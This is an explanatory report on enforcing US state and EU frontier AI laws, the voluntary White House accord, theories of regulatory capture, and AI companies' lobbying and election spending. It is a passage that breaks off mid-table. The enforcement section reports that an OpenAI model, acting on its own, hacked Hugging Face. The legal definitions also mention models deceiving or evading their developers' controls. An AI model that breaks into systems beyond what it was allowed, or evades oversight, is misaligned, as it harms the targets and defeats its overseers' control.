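# Enforcing the law against frontier AI developers with strong lobbying power: escalating sanctions, citizen suits and safeguards against regulatory capture

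## The rules frontier AI developers face and who can enforce them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of others. For years they mostly followed safety rules they had written themselves, but that has changed since 2025. The European Union now has binding duties for general-purpose models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from a Washington think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three US states with frontier AI laws.

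A binding rule needs someone who is able and willing to enforce it. Frontier AI developers are rich, know the technology better than most officials do, and lobby over the rules that bind them. Enforcement design means deciding who can act against these companies and with what powers, including what outsiders may do when officials do nothing.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

When a legislature makes a rule, such as requiring companies to report a serious accident within three days, someone still has to enforce it. That means noticing that a report never came, gathering proof, deciding that the case is worth pursuing, and winning it before a court or agency that can impose a sanction. If any of these steps fails, the rule may achieve little beyond what the company would have done anyway.

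A *public enforcer* is a government body that can investigate and sanction violators. It may be a specialised regulator or a state's attorney general, the official who brings cases in the state's name. The usual sanction is a *civil penalty*, a sum that a court or agency orders a violator to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can therefore prevent the release of an AI model, whereas a civil penalty penalises a release that has already happened.

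A *private right of action* lets a private person sue over a violation of a statute, but only if the statute grants that right. If it doesn't, a person who learns of a violation can report it to a public enforcer but can't make the enforcer act.

### Four laws

California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with laws built on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act is much broader, and only its Chapter V deals with general-purpose models.

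The state laws share three definitions. A *frontier model* is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

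| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start | Who may enforce | May a private person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General only | Not for penalties; certain safety employees may sue over retaliation |
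| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models in New York in whole or part | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | No |
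| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training data; for systemic risk, also test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Act grants no such right; approved consumer bodies may bring collective actions under a separate directive |

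The California entries follow the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) lists no later amendment to the penalty section. The New York entries follow A. 9449, which repeals the 2025 version and replaces it with a new article, as given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries follow SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

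The central duty in the state laws is for a large frontier developer to write and follow a framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The legislature picks the topics, such as the security of unreleased models or the risks of using a model inside the company, and the company writes the content, so a court would mostly be holding the company to its own text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the logic of this approach, in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

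A vague framework is hard to breach, which weakens these duties. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is a little tighter because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while in California and Illinois it need only describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives its office a general power to make rules under the Act, which could in time make the duties more specific.

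Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty sections in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A young company with a very large computing budget and little revenue would therefore have duties with no matching penalty in the same Act.

The office that receives the information is also often not the one that can sue. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York's new office must "consider" passing reports on to the Attorney General. Illinois has developers report to its agency and its Attorney General at the same time, which looks like the better arrangement. All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will mostly not know what is in them. Members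 of the public can also file incident reports. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Under these Acts, the attorneys general can win only money, at most $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. None of the three Acts provides for an injunction against a breach of the safety duties. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This rule is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the specific sanction is $1,000 a day and the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's safety. The European Commission has a stronger power, since it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

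Private persons have almost no way to enforce state frontier AI laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Cities also have little room to act, because Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power and California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

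Still, each of the three Acts preserves rights and remedies under other laws. Shortly before the Illinois governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman called it an open question whether private litigants could use a violation to support another claim, such as one under a general consumer protection statute. An attorney general can also seek an injunction wherever another statute allows one.

All three states also let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. This option covers incident reporting in California and New York, and it can cover the whole Act in Illinois. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. Akerman points out that the Illinois Attorney General could then end up enforcing federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce.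 This is mostly hypothetical for now, because Congress has passed no comparable law.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes an early example of public enforcement. It reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company, ordering it to hand over information, after an OpenAI model, acting on its own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bonta spoke of a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks, both during testing and after release.

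SB 53 may not be enough to support such a case by itself. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does modest damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could still investigate whether the company had followed its own framework. This is probably the more promising approach, though the result would depend on how much the company had promised.

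### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the President's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

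On paper the accord goes further than SB 53 in places, since California requires no outside audit, but its commitments are weakly worded. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by someone who worked at CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the accord with the agreements that CFIUS negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and no one can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly and work on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing.

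A signatory that breaks the accord faces no legal consequence under the accord itself. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objected that the companies may define safety on their own terms, with no stated consequences for a breach.

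Other laws could give the promise some force indirectly. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The California Attorney General might therefore have a case against a large developer that tells the public it has all four layers in place when it has two. The Attorney General might also have a case if the company copies the four layers into its own framework and then ignores them. Both companies would have created the legal risk by saying something more definite than the accord does, which a cautious legal department would advise against.

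The accord leaves open whether its measures should one day become law. The President has set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Baker Botts says its task includes considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

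### Why these companies are hard to enforce against

Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen firms. With so few to watch, an agency can get to know each one, unlike an inspectorate responsible for thousands of restaurants. But there will also be few cases, so courts will be slow to settle the meaning of terms like "materially contribute". Each case will attract wide public attention and involve a company that can afford to fight it for years.

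The companies have the advantage in both money and expertise. A large frontier developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering the new laws, which should give the state offices a steadier income than an ordinary budget line. SB 53 has no such levy. Expertise is harder for regulators to obtain than funding. Ziosi assumes that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and Akerman suggests that Illinois turned to private auditors partly because the state may lack its own expertise.

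Both government and AI companies want people with this expertise. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a state office will have to compete with two of the companies it oversees to hire such people.

Sanctions imposed afterwards are also poorly suited to the possible harms. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a court can fine the developer but cannot get the copies back, just as it cannot reverse deaths. Waiting for proof is therefore dangerous, but Ziosi also warns that AI changes so fast that a government which acts too early may lock in rules that do not work. The state laws address this dilemma by requiring developers to provide information first. That approach is defensible, but it leaves the enforcer with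 the weakest powers in the cases that matter most.

Finally, governments want things from these companies. SB 53's first finding is that California leads the world in AI through its companies and universities. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a company that supplies the Defense Department, for example, may be able to use its contract to avoid a state duty. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for keeping America in the lead.

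How far such interests soften enforcement is hard to measure, but they have not stopped it so far. Under the same administration that praised "tremendous self-policing," the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from their executives.

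## What regulatory capture means and how it is shown

If a state attorney general dropped an inquiry into a frontier developer, that alone would not prove that the company had captured the office. Critics would probably say it had, and they might be right, but the office may instead have run out of money, or its lawyers may have thought the case weak.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry deliberately steers regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own interest. This definition follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). One bad decision is therefore not enough to show capture. An industry can capture the legislature that writes a law as well as the agency that applies it.

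### What capture is not

If a developer reports a serious incident two weeks late and the state office that receives the report does nothing, the inaction could have several quite different explanations.

If the office has three employees and many unread reports, it lacks resources, and more staff would fix the problem. This would be capture only if the industry had worked to keep the budget small, and then the industry would have captured the legislature rather than the office.

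Or the developer's engineers may have truthfully explained that they needed the time to reconstruct what their model had done. Regulators need a good deal of this honest persuasion, since companies often have facts that nobody else has.

Lobbying is the attempt to influence officials. It is mostly legal, often fails, and sometimes makes a rule better for the public. Capture is one possible result.

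Corruption means that an official abuses a post for private gain, for example by taking a bribe. An industry can capture a regulator without breaking the law, by steering it with campaign donations and job prospects. Some writers merge capture with corruption. *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (Brezis, 2017) describes regulatory capture as an unlawful practice, which would exclude these legal forms of influence. Corruption can also occur without capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recounts how staff of the Minerals Management Service, which collected US royalties on oil and gas, accepted food, drinks and lodging from the industry. The gifts broke federal ethics guidelines whether or not they affected the agency's decisions, but showing capture would also require evidence that the decisions changed.

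### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, a Chicago economist. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and benefits most from how it works. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

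The state can coerce people, which no company may do, and Stigler listed four ways an industry may want to use that power. It may seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or help with fixing prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because cash subsidies attract new rivals who take a share of them. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, when he wrote, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

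To explain why voters put up with this despite their much greater numbers, Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

A rule might give five firms $200 million each and cost 100 million people $10 each, so that the gains and the losses both total $1 billion. If a campaign for the rule costs $20 million, a single firm could pay for all of it and still gain $180 million. To match that spending, two million opponents would each have to give the full $10 they stand to lose. Each of them also knows that one more $10 gift will not decide the matter, and that they will benefit from a victory even if they give nothing. For most people, the time it takes to read about the rule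 would be worth more than $10.

The result would be the same if the rule cost each person $15. There would then be a net loss of $500 million, but still no individual would have a good reason to fight the rule. Stigler thought the damage to everyone else normally exceeded the industry's gain. A lax safety rule is similar, because each person bears only a small extra risk and nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt.

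Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance.

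He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, since a licence keeps competitors out. More than half of the estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

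The economist Sam Peltzman gave a less one-sided account in 1976. In his model a regulator wants political support from both firms and consumers. Write support as S(p, π), where p is the price that the regulator allows and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. The regulator does best at the price where

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0,

which means that the support lost among consumers from a slightly higher price just equals the support gained among firms.

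The industry therefore does not get everything it wants. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut costs the firms almost nothing but pleases consumers. A regulator who wants support will make that cut. The same reasoning applies to the leniency of enforcement. Even a regulator who cares only about support will stop short of total leniency, and a public scandal will change where that regulator stops. Stigler also left some room for this, noting that politics lets outsiders into an industry's decisions.

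Peltzman has since applied the idea to rules that do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view that the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective favours large firms, which can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect and drove out many smaller banks. A rule can therefore protect both the public and large companies, so it is risky to infer capture from who benefits.

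### Hidden information and shared outlooks

Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated the state as a single actor. In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the legislature and the regulatory agency as separate actors. In their model, the legislature pays a firm to supply something without knowing the firm's true costs, and employs an agency to find them out. Sometimes the agency learns that the firm's costs are low, and it can either report this or conceal it.

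Suppose the firm's costs are $90 million but it claims they are $100 million. The agency's silence is then worth $10 million to the firm, which can offer officials favours in return, such as well-paid jobs later. These favours are worth less to the officials than they cost the firm. If the officials' benefit is only a tenth of that cost, the firm can make silence worth up to $1 million to them.

The legislature can prevent capture in two ways. It can make disclosure worth at least $1 million to the officials, or it can reduce the $10 million at stake, for instance by reimbursing the firm's actual costs instead of paying a fixed price. But a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to keep them down, so the second approach can waste money even when it prevents capture.

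The agency in this model may withhold what it knows but never lies, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding something or has found nothing. Incident reports under the state AI laws could pose the same problem, since most outsiders cannot see them.

The law professor James Kwak uses the term *cultural capture* for a form of capture that needs no exchange of favours. Regulators more readily accept a view from people they regard as their own kind (identity), look up to (status), or know and expect to meet again (relationships). For instance, a state official who studied machine learning alongside a developer's engineers might accept their account of a risk more readily than a consumer group's, even if the evidence for both was equally good.

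Carpenter and Moss describe a form of capture in which the regulator begins to think like the industry it regulates and may not realize it. They think this form is more likely to weaken safety rules than to create barriers against rivals, because a call for less regulation can unite a whole industry, while a barrier splits it into winners and losers.

Cultural capture seems a real danger in a field where a few companies employ many of the skilled people. Although it is the easiest kind of capture to allege, it is the hardest to prove, because a regulator who shares the industry's view may have concluded that the view is correct.

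### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily, and they ask for proof in three steps.

1. **State what the public interest requires.** The account must be *defeasible*, which means that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. It might rest on what democratic majorities have repeatedly chosen or on a calculation of costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these.
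2. **Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.** In the example of the late report, one would need evidence that the office had begun to let late reports pass, and that this left the public less safe.
3. **Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.** Its efforts must have been effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

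The third step is the most important for separating proof from suspicion. Almost every industry has a motive to weaken its regulation, so motive is weak evidence of capture. Benefit is also weak evidence, because all regulation redistributes income and anyone who looks for winners will find some, as the economist Roger Noll, cited by Carpenter and Moss, observed. Stigler, by contrast, had recommended inferring a rule's true purpose from its effects.

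A dispute over cotton dust rules shows how inferring capture can go wrong. Large American textile firms stopped pressing for changes to a workplace dust standard once they had complied with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have lasted because laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

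Even a vivid document may be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would lean more towards the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since. It is good evidence of what one railway lawyer expected, but it cannot show what the commission later did.

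Hardly any case passes all three steps. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but admit that even there, proof of industry action and intent is hard to find. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, and defend it on the ground that mistaken claims of capture are currently more common.

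That is a reasonable standard for an accusation, but it seems too high for taking precautions, because the company or the agency usually holds the documents that would show intent, and a legislature may never see them. A legislature designing an enforcement system needs only to judge that capture is likely and harmful enough to guard against.

### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss also object to classifying agencies as either captured or not. In *weak capture*, industry influence makes regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In *strong capture*, the damage is so great that the public would be better off without the rule, or with an entirely new rule and agency. Both terms refer to the harm to the public, regardless of the industry's efforts. A rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry would still count as weakly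 captured if the public benefited from it overall.

At the end of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. This is an informed guess, since nobody has counted. If it is roughly right, an agency's capture is a poor argument for abolishing it, although people from Stigler onwards have often made that argument.

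The industry may even want abolition. Carpenter and Moss use the term *corrosive capture* for cases where firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. One possible method is to have a lenient national regulator override stricter state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. Corrosive capture is the kind that matters most for enforcement, because a company that fears a strict law can try to influence the people who apply it without getting the text changed.

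### A test on nursing-home inspectors

Many people believe that capture comes through the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tested this belief with data on Australian nursing-home inspectors' attitudes, their past jobs and future hopes, and how tough their enforcement actually was.

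Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and some were not tough. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, but a past in the industry did not predict identification or sympathy. Inspectors who hoped to move into an industry job tended to show those two attitudes.

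Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how tough they were in practice. An inspector might sympathize with a nursing home's managers and still write up its violations. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the person, and that it is a flawed policy to ban regulators from hiring people from the industry or leaving to work in it.

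The study gives strong reason not to infer capture from an inspector's work history. It does not settle the question for frontier AI, because nursing-home inspectors visit many homes and apply standards to things they can see, while an AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen companies and rely heavily on what they report. Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. An agency could therefore become more lenient even if no inspector's views changed, and comparing individual inspectors would not reveal this.

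Later work also has difficulty separating attitudes from conduct. Wood (2012), in *An Exploratory Study of Staff Capture at the South African Inspectorate*, surveyed 102 staff of South Africa's prison inspectorate and reported significant levels of capture. He counted staff as captured to the extent that they did not protect the exclusive interests of prisoners. By that measure, a staff member who sympathises with prison officers is partly captured even if they handle every complaint properly.

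In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) describe two sides in the continuing dispute over the revolving door. One side claims that former regulators help their new employers comply, and that the prospect of such jobs encourages aggressive enforcement. The other fears that the revolving door exposes officials to capture. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo object that both sides treat it as one practice. The Australian data support this objection, since officials who had come from an industry had different attitudes from those who hoped to join it.

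### Is "capture" just a name for policies one dislikes?

Reiss argues that "capture" is a "boo-word". Once someone calls an agency captured, people presume that the results are bad and stop looking at them. Yet a close relationship with industry can give a regulator information it could not get otherwise, and other scholars praise such relationships as collaboration. In her view, capture and collaboration differ in degree, or people decide which one it was after seeing the results.

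Her main example is aviation. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of most sanctions. In 2001 it also guaranteed not to release the reports under freedom-of-information law. The programmes, which a cynic would call capture, produced about 900,000 reports, and fatal accidents among commercial carriers became extremely rare. Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the decline, since many other things changed too.

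She contrasts this with Southwest Airlines. An FAA inspector warned of fatigue cracks in the airline's planes as early as 2003, but a more senior inspector was close to Southwest's management, and FAA staff let the planes fly and even told the airline about inspections in advance. In 2007 many of its planes turned out to violate a safety directive.

Reiss is right that closeness alone cannot tell these cases apart, but the three-step standard can. If the public interest is fewer accidents, the reporting programmes probably served it, so a charge of capture fails at the second step. Advance warning of inspections clearly did not serve it, so that charge passes the second step, but anyone making it must still show how far Southwest's managers sought the favours. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because Reiss uses "capture" for any extremely close relationship, while Carpenter and Moss use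 it only where the public loses.

The objection still has some force, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about capture, and no definition can prevent that. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls capture a "much-abused" idea and asks for more rigour in its use. The standard helps because it requires an accuser to say beforehand what good policy would look like, so others can dispute a specific claim.

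### Two hypothetical AI rules

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to send it complete logs of every safety test. The developers lobby hard against this, and the state office agrees to accept a short summary instead, but keeps the right to demand the full logs. The developers save money and get nearly what they asked for.

The first step is to say what the rule is for. Plausibly, it should reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to justify its costs. Officials had opened only two of the 400 files they received in a year, and a central archive of dangerous test results would attract thieves, so the lighter rule serves the public at least as well as the old one. The developers intended and caused the change, but it did not move policy away from the public interest, so it is not capture. That conclusion would change if officials later asked for logs and regularly accepted a refusal.

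For the opposite case, suppose that five established developers persuade a legislature to require a licence for every new model above a certain size. Each licence requires $50 million of tests at one of two approved laboratories, and the five have booked both for the next two years. The rule is strict, and safety advocates may well welcome it. It also keeps new rivals out of the market, which is the favour that Stigler expected industries to want most. (The actual state laws lean the other way, since most of their duties fall only on large developers.)

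Excluding rivals does not by itself prove capture. If the legislature approved two laboratories because only two were competent, the rule may need changing, but it is not a result of capture. Internal messages showing that the five firms asked for the limit because it would keep newcomers from getting a booking would be much better evidence. Proving capture would also require showing that approving more laboratories would have been just as safe.

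Whether the capture is weak or strong then depends on whether the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Suppose the tests prevent $800 million of expected harm a year and cost $200 million, while the loss of competition costs the public another $300 million. The rule still leaves the public $300 million better off, so the capture is weak. A version with more laboratories might be worth $600 million, so the obvious answer is to repair the rule. If the loss of competition came to $900 million instead, the public would be $300 million worse off than with no rule, and the capture would be strong. But for AI, the estimate of prevented harm is mostly guesswork, and an analyst who put it at $2 billion would call the capture weak even with the $900 million loss.

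## How frontier AI developers lobby and what their influence has changed

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. These filings give the most reliable figures on the AI industry's political activity, but they leave out election spending and lobbying of state governments, which wrote the first frontier AI laws.

### Federal lobbying

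Meta spends the most in Washington, but Anthropic and OpenAI are growing quickly. Their federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars, was:

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The earlier figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's second-quarter figure is the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus the first-quarter figure. Infobae is the source for the third quarter, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) is the source for Meta. Anthropic spent almost six times as much in its latest quarter as the $360,000 it spent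 in the first quarter of 2025. The chip maker Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying statute. That difference makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain how the same three filings could produce two totals. My guess is that POGO added something else, such as the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Adding those to a client's total could count the same money twice. The $5.79 million figure is safer because anyone can reproduce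 it from the filings.

Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure is a poor measure of what frontier developers spend because it covers every client with an interest in AI. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* lists health care, media, finance and defence among them. Truthout reports that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year on lobbying, compared with millions for a major defence technology firm.

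None of these sums measures influence. A filing lists a bill or subject but not which side the company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. OpenAI's latest filing, for example, covers oversight of AI safety, but the company could have asked for more oversight or for less. And a company that hopes investors will value it at more than $1 trillion can easily afford $2 million a quarter, so it could lobby even where it has little hope of winning.

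In June 2026, while Anthropic's lobbying spending was at a record high, the government halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the industry also "lost resoundingly" when it tried to get Congress to block state AI laws. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Financial Times, quotes her as adding that little else changed in regulation, so the companies still had a good quarter. In the same report, the policy analyst Gregory Allen complains that federal AI policy resembles letters to single companies more than rules for everyone. If he is right, private access to officials matters more than the spending totals suggest, because an official who decides case by case can favour one company without changing any rule.

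### Money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry spent far more on elections than on federal lobbying. Most of the money went through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks opposed each other in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic's side of the industry. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, though Public First supplied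 its own figure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

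Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but that may not be because of its spending, since many of them were running in safe seats. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still too close to call. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. If, for example, 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without help and the other eight had an even chance, about 42 would be expected to win even if the money had no effect.

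Wins in safe seats therefore aren't evidence that a donor swayed voters or that voters liked the donor's policy, though they do show where the donor chose to build relationships. A member of Congress who never needed the money may still take the donor's call, and a group that mainly wants to stop legislation needs fewer allies in Congress than one that wants to pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

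Shortly before polling day, Sledge combined federal election records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate.

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning. At most, the spending against him may have kept him out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

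Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general election where it spent the most, as Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

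### Influence without campaign money

Much of a company's influence never appears in a spending report. For an early study of AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organisations. These are the channels of influence that the experts named most often:

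| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
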